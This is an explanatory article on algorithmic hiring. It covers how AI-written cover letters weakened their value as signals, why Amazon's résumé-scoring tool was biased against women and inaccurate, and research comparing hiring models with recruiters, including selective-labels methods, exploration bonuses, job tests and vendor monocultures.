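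Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. They had a language model score each application on nine points, such as whether the applicant had read the job description and understood the task. Before ChatGPT, a letter that was one standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average asking price was about $149. Employers had good reason to value better letters, because the applicants who wrote them had spent more time on them and were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers gave the letters much less weight, and a tailored letter no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the work.

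To find out who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the data before ChatGPT. They then removed the letters from the model, so that employers could judge applicants only by their price and visible record, such as ratings from earlier jobs. These were the results:

| Outcome | Change without informative letters |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most capable fifth of workers | −19% |
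| Hiring of the least capable fifth | +14% |
| Average pay | −5% |
| Hires per job posted | −1.5% |

The most capable workers lose because they tend to charge more, and without the letters they can't show that they are worth it. Their visible records explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers are about as well off as before, because they get less capable workers but pay them less. Hires per job fall only slightly, which fits the earlier arithmetic. Losing even the most useful signal in this market changes who gets the work far more than how many people get work.

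This is a simulation of an extreme case, and real employers can look for other evidence. Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) examined what employers on the same website did after it gave some paying members a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers relied more on applicants' reputation scores, which are based on past work on the site, and the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Total hiring didn't change noticeably. Reputation scores are harder to fake than letters, but newcomers don't have them. Capable newcomers may therefore lose the most, since a good letter was one of the few ways they could stand out.

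Experiments elsewhere suggest smaller effects. According to Columbia Business School, a study by Bo Cowgill and colleagues found that generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but didn't get them more interviews, because it mainly improved the standard passages that recruiters care little about.

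AI writing tools should help some capable people. An electrician who writes badly, or is applying in a second language, no longer has to lose out to a worse electrician who writes well. Letters on Freelancer.com were informative partly because understanding a written description is part of a freelance programmer's work. For jobs that involve little writing, employers may lose less when letters stop being informative. But if they use a language model to read the applications, it may favour text it generated.

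Employers have also become suspicious of applicants. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI. Like the 88% in *Hidden Workers*, this is a share of recruiters and doesn't measure how many candidates they turned away.

The World Economic Forum expects employers to rely more on referrals, since a colleague who recommends someone has something to lose if the new person turns out badly. It warns that this would favour people with the right friends. Employers using Ashby have not yet made this shift. Perry found that the share of their hires who had applied directly rose from 38% in early 2021 to 52% in early 2026, while the share who were referred fell to about 17%.

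## Why did Amazon abandon its recruiting tool?

Knock-out filters apply rules that somebody at the company chose, but a program that uses supervised learning works out its own rules from past cases. An employer can therefore end up marking people down for reasons that nobody chose and few would defend. The best-known example is Amazon's software for finding and scoring job candidates, which the company began building in 2014 and had abandoned by early 2017. The software gave lower scores to résumés that suggested the applicant was a woman. Many retellings leave out that it was apparently also bad at finding people who could do the job.

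### What Amazon built

Nearly everything known about the tool comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five people familiar with the project. They said a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, set out to build software that could search the web for people worth recruiting. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One source said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people.

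The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location. It trained them on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of which came from men. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from these résumés.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool wasn't treating men and women alike for software jobs and other technical posts. The tool gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. It gave higher scores to résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon edited the programs to treat certain terms as neutral, but it couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't disadvantage women in other ways. Executives eventually lost hope in the project, and the company disbanded the team.

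### How a model learns to mark down a word

A program can learn to mark down women even if it isn't given anyone's gender. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied for programming jobs, and the women were as good at the work as the men. Recruiters put forward 30% of the men but only 15% of the women. An engineer then trains a program on the words in the 1,000 résumés and the recruiters' decisions, but leaves out the applicants' gender.

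The word "women's" appears on 100 of the women's résumés and none of the men's, while "softball" appears on 100 of the women's and 30 of the men's. The two words often appear together because 80 of the women mention a women's softball team. The recruiters paid no attention to either word.

| Words on the résumé | Women | Men | Put forward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women's", with or without "softball" | 100 | 0 | 15 | 15% |
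| "Softball" only | 20 | 30 | 12 | 24% |
| Neither | 80 | 770 | 243 | 28.6% |

A simple program scores each new applicant by the past success rate of résumés with the same words. An applicant who mentions a women's chess club scores 15%, and an otherwise identical applicant who doesn't scores 28.6%. The word "women's" lowers the score because it is a proxy for gender, not because it is related to programming ability. Only women used it in the past résumés, and the recruiters put forward fewer women.

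Now suppose the engineer notices this, deletes "women's" from every résumé and trains the program again:

| Words left on the résumé | Women | Men | Put forward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Softball" | 100 | 30 | 24 | 18.5% |
| No "softball" | 100 | 770 | 246 | 28.3% |

Deleting "women's" more than doubled the penalty for "softball", from 4.6 percentage points to 9.8. Before the deletion, "women's" accounted for most of the rejections of women who played softball. Without it, "softball" is the best remaining clue to who was a woman, so much of the penalty shifts to that word. Men who play softball now get lower scores too.

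After the deletion, the average woman scores 4.5 points below the average man, instead of 7.1. In this example, the engineer could close the remaining gap by also deleting "softball", but Amazon's models had about 50,000 terms each.

Small differences in score also matter more when an employer considers only the top-ranked applicants. If the employer in the example used the first version of the program and interviewed only people with the highest score, 96% of the men and 40% of the women would be eligible. The impact ratio for women would be 0.42, worse than the recruiters' ratio of 0.5. After the deletion, it would be 0.52. Women lose out when their résumés reveal their gender, but a woman whose résumé contains neither word scores the same as a man.

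### How much gender is left in a résumé

The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*, guidance published under President Biden, advises designers to remove any proxy they identify. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) tested how far this is possible for gender. They started with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. So that differences in occupation would not reveal gender, they paired each man's résumé, where possible, with one from a woman with a similar degree, field, skills and experience, which left 348,000 résumés. They then trained models to predict each applicant's gender as they removed more and more of the text.

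The scores in the table show how often a model would correctly identify the woman's résumé if given one from a man and one from a woman. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the researchers removed | Simple word-based model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | |
| Names and contact details | 0.78 | |
| Also gendered words, such as "womens" and "waitress" | 0.75 | |
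| Also hobbies | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | | 0.54 |

Removing names and explicitly gendered words, which is roughly what Amazon's engineers tried with "women's", left most of the information about gender in place. A more capable model recovered some of what the simple one had lost, probably because it could use context and style as well as single words. Terms that indicated a woman included "Wellesley" (a women's college), "ballet" and "Pinterest", while those that indicated a man included "eagle", "scout", "forklift" and "sergeant". "Executed" and "captured" were not among the 20 verbs that most strongly indicated a man, so the verbs associated with men may differ from one set of résumés to another.

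Some of these terms are relevant to a job. A warehouse manager needs to know who can drive a forklift, and a former sergeant has experience leading people. To see how deleting terms affects screening, Parasurama and Sedoc trained another model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. They could lower the gender score to about 0.7 without making these predictions worse. Lowering it further made them worse, and the screening model was useless by the time gender was almost completely hidden.

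That loss may be overstated, because the model was trained to match recruiters' past callbacks. If the recruiters were biased, a model that stops using gender should match them less well, and that part of the loss would be an improvement. The gender scores after heavy deletion may also be too low, because the researchers didn't retrain the gender model each time they removed more terms. A retrained model could have shifted weight to the remaining terms, as in the softball example.

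Parasurama and Sedoc recommend also putting limits on the results, for example by requiring a ranked list to contain a certain share of women. LinkedIn has done this in its search tool for recruiters. Employers need to know applicants' gender to do this, so they can't simply withhold that information and assume the program is fair.

### Three faults with different remedies

An employer can have biased outcomes in its data, an unrepresentative pool of applicants, or a model that predicts badly, and can have any one of these problems without the others. People often explain the Amazon case by saying that the training data came mostly from men, which does not distinguish among the three.

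Biased outcomes caused the trouble in the softball example, where recruiters had put forward too few women. Adding more women's résumés wouldn't have helped if recruiters had treated those women the same way. The employer would have needed a better measure of success, such as how well people did the work, though managers' ratings can be biased too.

A mostly male applicant pool is not enough by itself to bias a program that compares successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. Suppose the recruiters had put forward 30% of the women as well as 30% of the men. Every row of the table would then have a success rate of 30%, so the program would not learn to penalize the word "women's", even though four-fifths of the applicants were still men. But the same pool can bias a program that only looks for résumés resembling those of past recruits. Only 10% of the successful résumés would contain "women's",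 so such a program could treat the word as untypical and lower the résumé's score.

Having few women in the data also makes a program's estimates unreliable. If four graduates of a women's college had applied, each with a 30% chance of success, there was a 24% chance that all four failed, and a poorly built model would then score the college's graduates lower. But chance would also make other women's colleges look unusually good, so it doesn't easily explain why several terms linked to women all lowered the score.

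It is unclear which of these happened at Amazon. Dastin wrote that the models learned from patterns in résumés submitted to the company, but didn't say whether they compared successful applicants with rejected ones. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a program that looked for résumés like those of Amazon's existing engineers. Parasurama and Sedoc say instead that the model learned from hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. Both accounts rely on Dastin's Reuters article.

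The evidence that the tool predicted poorly is at least as strong as the evidence of gender bias. Dastin's sources said that it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that its results were almost random. They blamed problems with the underlying data. They also said the models gave little weight to skills that were common among technology applicants, such as knowing particular programming languages. This is a natural result of training on applicants. If nearly everyone who applies for a programming job lists the same language, knowing that language can't separate those who succeeded from those who failed, so the model has to rely on details that vary, such as choice of verbs.

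With so many terms, some will look useful by chance. If none of 50,000 terms were related to success, a statistical test that wrongly flags one term in 20 would still flag about 2,500 of them. Splitting the data among 500 jobs and locations would make this worse, because each model would have fewer résumés to learn from. The team also wanted to score people it found on the web, who may describe themselves differently from people applying for a job. These explanations are plausible, but nobody outside Amazon has been able to check them.

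The tool's results could be both almost random and biased against women because a score can be unrelated to ability and still be related to gender. Ranking programmers by height, for example, would favor men without identifying the better programmers. Without the gender bias, Amazon's tool would still have recommended people who couldn't do the work.

The tool's poor recommendations may have mattered more to Amazon's decision than its bias. Amazon knew about the bias in 2015 but didn't disband the team until about a year or more later. *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), an article in the British trade magazine Recruiter, cites the magazine's own information that Amazon had many reasons for stopping, including that the tool never returned strong candidates.

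### What the sources and Amazon said

All five of Dastin's sources were anonymous, and Amazon has never published the models, the training data or any error rates. Nobody outside the company knows how many points a résumé lost for containing "women's", or whether the penalty was large enough to change who ranked highest. Nobody has published a comparison of the models with Amazon's recruiters either. If the models learned their bias from past hiring decisions, the people who made those decisions were biased too, and the software may have been more or less biased than they were. Researchers have since compared similar models with recruiters at other firms.

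Amazon and the sources appear to disagree about whether anybody used the tool. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new staff but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates," but Dastin adds that the company didn't dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both details come from the later version of the story. In an early version, reproduced in Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Amazon declined to comment on the tool and said only that it was committed to diversity and equality.

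Both statements could be true if Amazon doesn't count glancing at a list of suggestions as evaluating someone. But a recruiter who looks at such a list is likely to contact some of the people on it, and a woman missing from it would never find out. The tool may therefore have kept some women from getting an interview, although no one has identified a case.

### How retellings changed the story

Some later accounts make stronger claims than Dastin's original report. The White House guidance says the tool "rejected women applicants", and *Automating Discrimination*, a law review article, says it rejected people who had gone to women's colleges. Dastin reported that the tool gave some résumés lower scores, but he did not describe automatic rejections. A low ranking can amount to a rejection, but his sources said recruiters also had other ways of finding people.

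Retellings have also changed the dates. Goodman writes that Amazon cancelled the project a year after it began, but that is about when the company noticed the problem. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives roughly the right length of time, but its title suggests that the tool was in regular use rather than an experiment.

Amazon's tool made random recommendations as well as biased ones, but the most common simplification is that bias alone ended the project. *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018) has a headline to that effect, though the article also mentions the random recommendations. This simplification suggests that the tool would have been good if it had been fair to women.

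### What Amazon did next

Amazon kept a much reduced version of the software for simple tasks such as removing duplicate candidate profiles, according to one of Dastin's sources. Another said the company had formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

In 2022 the news site Recode reported on a leaked internal Amazon paper about a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign*, which summarises that report, the system compared applicants with current employees who performed well, in order to predict who would succeed in certain corporate and warehouse jobs. Applicants it predicted would succeed were sent to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. Amazon was offering buyouts to hundreds of recruiters at about the same time, but ERE warns against assuming a connection,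 since the company was also cutting jobs elsewhere and needed to hire fewer people.

Training the program on people who do the job well is better than training it on people who applied or impressed a recruiter. But that data still leaves out everyone Amazon turned away, and if most of the good performers are men, the program can learn to favour men's résumés.

According to the leaked paper, written in 2021, the model's precision was "comparable to that of the manual process" and there was no evidence of adverse impact. Precision is the share of the people a model selects who turn out to be suitable. If a model selects ten people and eight are suitable, its precision is 80%, whether it missed five other suitable applicants or 500. The paper's claim therefore means that the model was about as good as recruiters at avoiding unsuitable people, but precision does not measure how many suitable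 people it rejected.

On its website, Amazon describes a tool that works in much the same way. For some jobs, machine learning picks out applicants who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumé, and recruiters review everyone else. This is safer than a knock-out filter because the program can't reject anybody, but it can still put the others at a disadvantage if the people it picks take most of the interview places. Amazon says, without giving figures, that more applicants reach the next stage when the tool is used, that successful candidates tend to be more diverse, and that the company checks results by race and gender.

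In April 2026 Amazon launched Amazon Connect Talent, hiring software for other companies that need many workers quickly, such as shops before Christmas (CGTN, 2026). Amazon itself hired about 250,000 seasonal workers in 2025. The software reads a job description and drafts interview questions and scoring criteria, which a recruiter can change and must approve. It then interviews applicants by voice at any hour and scores their answers. *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs*, published by Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, says that interviews usually last 10 to 20 minutes and that recruiters make the final decision.

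Connect Talent avoids some of the earlier tool's weaknesses. It asks applicants about the work, as a structured interview does, instead of searching their résumés for words that might indicate a good candidate. According to Amazon, recruiters see scores, transcripts and notes, but not names or résumés. The software still holds a spoken conversation with each applicant, however, and an answer about running a women's football team would suggest the applicant's gender.

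AWS also says that the assessments draw on Amazon's "decades of hiring data and science". If those data record past decisions about whom to hire, using them would bring back the problem of biased outcomes. Data on job performance might be more useful. The company says that scoring everyone by the same criteria reduces human preconceptions, but the abandoned tool also applied the same criteria, including the penalty for "women's", to every résumé it scored for a given job. The company's FAQs give no predictive validity or selection rates by group.

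In Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, AWS head Matt Garman said that such software lets recruiters spend less time on administration and more on finding good candidates and answering their questions. He also said it would bring more candidates into the hiring process. That could help capable people who now never get past the first screen.

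## Do algorithms trained on past hiring choose better than recruiters?

At firms other than Amazon, economists have compared software trained on past hiring with human recruiters. The software usually picked people who did better by the employer's standards. Whether it also gave overlooked groups a better chance depended on how its designers built it and how recruiters had behaved in the past.

### The outcomes employers never see

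An employer learns how applicants perform only if it selects them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the employer's choices determine which applicants get a label, the recorded outcome that a program learns from.

Li and colleagues describe several ways in which developers deal with the missing labels:

- They can train a model to predict whom recruiters will interview. This uses data on every applicant, but at best it produces a copy of the recruiters.
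- They can train it to predict who gets hired, and count everyone the recruiters rejected as a failure. A group that recruiters seldom interview then looks weak, however good its members are.
- They can train it only on people the firm interviewed. The model then has to guess about applicants who are unlike anyone in that group.

Even a model trained only on interviewees can misjudge applicants if recruiters choose whom to interview using information missing from the data. If 50 theatre graduates apply and recruiters interview the five most impressive, the model will overrate the other 45 because it learns about theatre graduates only from those five.

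### Recruiters against two models

Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained two models on people the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each model then selected applicants to interview from the roughly 40,000 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019, choosing as many as the recruiters had.

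The standard model used supervised learning to estimate each applicant's chance of getting the job if interviewed, and picked those with the highest chance. It was not very accurate. Given one interviewee who got the job and one who didn't, it ranked the successful one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other model made the same kind of estimate but raised the scores of applicants whose estimates were more uncertain.

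| | Recruiters | Standard model | Model with uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share who were women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share the firm would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The standard model tripled the success rate of interviews but cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The model with the bonus did much better than the recruiters on both measures, so the recruiters can't have been giving up quality in order to interview a more diverse group. They were also choosing weaker candidates over stronger ones within the same groups. An employer that tried only the standard model might wrongly conclude that it had to choose between quality and diversity.

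### How the uncertainty bonus works

A firm that always interviews the applicants who look best on past data never learns about anyone else. Interviewing less familiar applicants, which computer scientists call exploration, costs something now but improves later choices. Li and colleagues used this rule:

score = predicted success + 1.96 × uncertainty

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the usual 95% margin of error, so the score is roughly the most optimistic estimate that the data allow. Suppose one applicant has a predicted success of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and another has 0.28 with an uncertainty of 0.10:

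- The first scores 0.30 + 1.96 × 0.02 = 0.34.
- The second scores 0.28 + 1.96 × 0.10 = 0.48.

The standard model would interview the first applicant, while the model with the bonus would interview the second. If the firm interviews many people like the second applicant and 28% of them get jobs, the uncertainty shrinks. Once it falls to 0.02, people like the second applicant score 0.32 and rank below the first. If they do better than expected and the prediction rises to 0.35, they keep getting interviews without a large bonus.

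The uncertainty depends on how unusual an applicant is among the people the model has learned from. With a single trait, the calculation is:

uncertainty = |*x* − average| ÷ √[(*x*₁ − average)² + (*x*₂ − average)² + …]

Here *x* is 1 for an applicant with a theatre degree and 0 for anyone else, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the values for past interviewees. If 10 of 1,000 past interviewees had a theatre degree, a theatre graduate's uncertainty is 0.31 and everyone else's is 0.003. If 100 did, the theatre graduate's uncertainty falls to 0.09. The real model calculates uncertainty from all the traits it uses together, including education, work history and race.

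The model was not programmed to increase diversity. It gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger bonuses on average, but a small advantage can matter a lot when only one in 20 applicants gets an interview.

Li and colleagues also simulated what would happen if Black applicants' chances of getting hired rose steadily during 2018. The model with the bonus soon selected more of them for interviews. The standard model took much longer to adjust because it was selecting so few. When the researchers instead simulated a fall in a minority group's chances, the model with the bonus sharply cut the number it selected from that group.

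### Estimating the missing outcomes

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues checked these estimates in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at people the firm had interviewed, whose outcomes they knew. They built a third model to imitate the recruiters and compared its picks with those of the other two. Each model picked the half of the interviewees it ranked highest. The firm had hired 17% of the people picked by the standard model but not the imitation model, and 7% of those picked by the imitation model but not the standard one. The result for the model with the bonus was almost the same. But this comparison could be unfair to recruiters, whose main skill may be rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview.

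The researchers therefore used the interviewees to stand in for similar applicants whom recruiters had rejected. Suppose a model would pick 100 applicants without a referral and 20 with one. Recruiters interviewed 10 from each group, and the firm hired 4 of those without a referral and 2 of those with one. Each interviewee without a referral counts for 10 applicants, and each one with a referral counts for 2. The estimate is (4 × 10) + (2 × 2) = 44 hires from 120 applicants, or 37%. This method produced the 32% and 27% in the table.

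The method works only if the applicants whom recruiters rejected were as good as the similar ones they interviewed. That is plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little more about them than the researchers did. But the data simplified some details. For example, recruiters saw which university an applicant had attended, while the researchers had only its rank.

To test this assumption, Li and colleagues compared recruiters at the firm, which assigned applications to them at random. Some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot quality that wasn't in the data, the strict ones should have picked better interviewees, but they didn't.

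The researchers also used this variation to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those who scored high on the model with the bonus and 6.3% of those who scored low. For the standard model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences favour the models, but they are small compared with their margins of error and could be due to chance. Overall, the evidence that the models beat the recruiters is good, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the second method.

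### Hiding race and setting quotas

The model with the bonus could see applicants' race, ethnicity and gender, which would be legally risky for a real employer. When Li and colleagues removed this information, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%. That was still above the recruiters' share and close to the 13% of applicants who were Black or Hispanic. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly.

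Asian applicants gained most when the model no longer had data on race, and their share of interviewees rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so a model that used race classed them as familiar and gave them smaller bonuses for unfamiliarity. Without race, the bonuses depended more on their jobs and degrees, which were less common.

The researchers also tried giving the standard model a quota, so that each group's share of interviews matched its share of applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters' rate. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to applying the quota to every batch of 100 applicants, whether or not that batch contained strong minority candidates. The results for minority applicants can't explain the whole drop, because they took less than a fifth of the interviews. Even if none of them had been hired and the other applicants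 had been hired at the same rate as before, the overall rate would have been about 26%. An employer could set a quota over a longer period, but this test is little guide to how well that would work.

### What one firm's records leave open

The study was a simulation on past data and did not affect who got an interview. The models could learn only from people whom both they and the recruiters had chosen, which limited how much the exploring model could explore. All the jobs required a bachelor's degree, so the study can't show whether the method would find capable people without one.

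The main measure of quality was whether the firm hired the person, which depends on its managers' judgement and on the applicant accepting the offer. If the managers were biased in interviews, a model could succeed by learning their preferences. It could also raise the hiring rate without finding better workers, because the method could steer a firm away from candidates who are likely to have competing offers, as Li said in Eastwood's *Exploration-based algorithms can improve hiring quality and diversity*. But when the researchers trained the models to predict job offers instead, they got similar results, so acceptance can't account for all of the gain.

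The firm had job performance ratings for only 180 of the hires in this analysis. Those with high scores from the imitation recruiter were less likely to get the top rating, while those with high scores from the offer-trained models were more likely to. This limited evidence suggests that recruiters weren't accepting a lower hiring rate in order to find better workers.

### A field experiment with software engineers

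Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, avoided much of the guesswork by having a company interview people its recruiters would have rejected. The company was hiring software engineers and had trained a model on four years of applications to predict who would get an offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged about 800 with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. Each of these was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to an automatic interview or the usual review. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

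Recruiters interviewed about half of the flagged applicants anyway. The automatic interviews added another 30%, and the remaining 20% had withdrawn. Cowgill could then work out how the extra people did:

pass rate of the extra people = rise in the share who got offers ÷ rise in the share interviewed

Recruiters would have rejected about 240 of the 800 flagged applicants, most often for a lack of qualifications. Roughly 90 of those 240 (37%) would have passed the company's own interviews. This is unusually direct evidence that recruiters wrongly reject some applicants.

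Candidates whom only the model had picked were 14% more likely to pass than those whom the model and the recruiters both liked, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill measured productivity by the lines of code they added and deleted, which is crude, although colleagues had to review the code first.

Many of the candidates the model chose had no referral, had no previous job, or had a degree from a less prestigious college. It also chose more women and members of racial minorities. Interviewers rated the model's candidates about the same as others for general aptitude but higher for leadership and cultural fit. Surprisingly, the model identified these qualities from résumés better than recruiters did.

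The company made an offer to everyone who passed, so these people didn't take places from other applicants, and total hiring rose. Some of them would have found work elsewhere, though they were less likely than others to mention a competing offer. In this case better screening probably increased the number of jobs filled, because the company was short of engineers.

The model could only add interviews, so the experiment doesn't show how many capable people were among the 39,000 or so applicants it didn't flag.

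### When a model can unlearn recruiters' bias

Cowgill thinks the company's model succeeded because the recruiters were inconsistent. The model counted every rejected applicant as a failure, so it should have learned the recruiters' prejudices. But while the recruiters usually passed over unconventional applicants, they sometimes interviewed one because of their mood or because the application reached a different recruiter. These chance interviews gave the model examples to learn from.

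Suppose recruiters always choose between one conventional and one unconventional applicant. If interviewed, 30% of conventional applicants would pass and 60% of unconventional ones would. The model sees only how often each type ends up with an offer:

| Recruiters choose the unconventional applicant | Unconventional applicants with offers | Conventional applicants with offers | The model prefers |
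|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 0.4 × 60% = 24% | 0.6 × 30% = 18% | Unconventional |
| 20% of the time | 0.2 × 60% = 12% | 0.8 × 30% = 24% | Conventional |

In this example, the model corrects recruiters' bias if they choose the unconventional applicant more than a third of the time (at 40%, for example). Below a third, it makes the bias worse. If recruiters choose the unconventional applicant only 20% of the time, the model selects the conventional one every time. If unconventional applicants were even better, fewer chance selections by recruiters would be enough for the model to select them.

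So a model can reduce one bias in a firm's data and entrench another, for example if recruiters disagree about the value of a particular degree but consistently mark down applicants of a certain race. The theory also assumes that recruiters' inconsistencies are random. If they interview an unconventional applicant only when they notice something special about her, the model will overrate others like her.

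The more closely a model fits recruiters' past decisions, the more of their bias it may have learned. The match with a firm's past choices that vendors advertise is therefore not evidence that their software chooses well.

### Job tests and minority hiring

Employers can also collect new information, such as test scores, instead of reading the same résumés differently. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a test over a year. Median tenure was more than 10% longer among workers hired with the test, and the gain was about as large for minority workers as for others. Minority applicants scored lower on average, which could have reduced their hiring, but Autor and Scarborough found no measurable change.

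Their explanation is that the informal screening already reflected the same average difference between groups, so the test did not lower managers' average estimate of minority applicants. It mainly helped managers tell stronger applicants from weaker ones within each group. A more accurate test would have reduced minority hiring if managers had previously overrated minority applicants, and increased it if they had underrated them.

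This result differs from that of Li and colleagues' standard model, which sharply reduced interviews of minority applicants. Adding a test to what managers know about applicants is a smaller change than letting a model choose the top 5% of them. How a more accurate screen affects a group therefore depends on the old screen as well as the new one.

### When managers overrule the score

Managers often want to make exceptions to a test because they have met the applicant. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) examined whether these exceptions improve hiring. It covered 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work, where the median worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced an online test at different times in different places. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the rating.

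The test increased the time that new workers stayed by just over 25%. A firm with a fixed number of posts would then hire about a fifth fewer people each year, so better screening can reduce job openings without reducing employment.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over a higher-rated one who went unhired. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose five higher-rated "green" applicants and five lower-rated "yellow" applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow hire was chosen over four unhired greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows over all five greens would have made ten, the maximum, so the exception rate is 40%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

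Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, which suggests that some exceptions were not based on useful knowledge. People hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average stayed about 6% less time, even compared with those hired by managers at the same location with similar applicants. The researchers also compared workers whom managers had hired despite a red rating with higher-rated applicants whom they had passed over and hired in a later month. The passed-over applicants rated green stayed about 14% longer than the workers rated red, and those rated yellow stayed about 12% longer.

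The workers hired as exceptions didn't produce more per hour either, where the researchers could measure it. Managers who thought they had a good reason to make an exception, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, were apparently often mistaken.

The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned down the job. The results held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, so refusals are less likely to be the whole explanation. These managers didn't supervise the people they hired, and the work was simple. A manager choosing a future colleague for a complicated job may know more that a test misses.

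Cowgill's recruiters tended instead to defer to the model. They agreed with it on 60% of flagged applicants when they didn't know its choice, leaving aside people who had withdrawn, and on 85% when they did. Their ratings added nothing to the prediction once Cowgill accounted for the model's score, so deferring was sensible in this case. But people may also defer to bad advice, as *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found with racially biased recommendations.

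### Following applicants to other employers

Researchers can also get around the selective-labels problem by tracking applicants wherever they go next. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, did this with people who had applied for technology jobs in the US in 2024. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. About a year later, the researchers found LinkedIn profiles for 835 of these applicants. They checked whether each had a new job or role, whether those who had been unemployed had found work, and how senior their latest job title was.

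The AI scores generally predicted these outcomes at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. They also did better than measures taken from the applicants' CVs. Yet the tool was trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three human experts. A model trained on so many ratings can average out individual raters' inconsistencies, much as Cowgill's theory suggests.

The outcomes Avery and colleagues use still depend on employers' decisions, though not on those of one firm's managers. An applicant may find a job quickly because she is good at interviews, and a senior title may reflect the position she already had when she applied, so neither outcome shows how well she does the work.

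## What happens when many employers use the same vendor's algorithm?

When one employer rejects an applicant, another may judge her differently. That is less likely if both buy their screening software from the same company. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many employers relying on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies used software from one vendor, HireVue.

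Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from another vendor, pymetrics, which let them follow the same people across many employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

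### How pymetrics chose whom to recommend

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics then used supervised learning:

1. At least 50 people who already did the job played the games, and their results became the examples of success.
2. pymetrics drew random profiles from its database as the contrasting examples.
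3. The model learned which patterns of play set the staff apart, and scored each applicant from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 earned a recommendation.

The people in the random profiles hadn't failed at the job, and most had probably never tried it. The model therefore measured how closely an applicant resembled current staff, as Amazon's abandoned tool did in Goodman's account. An employer could use its best workers as the examples, but the model might still learn traits they shared for reasons unrelated to the work.

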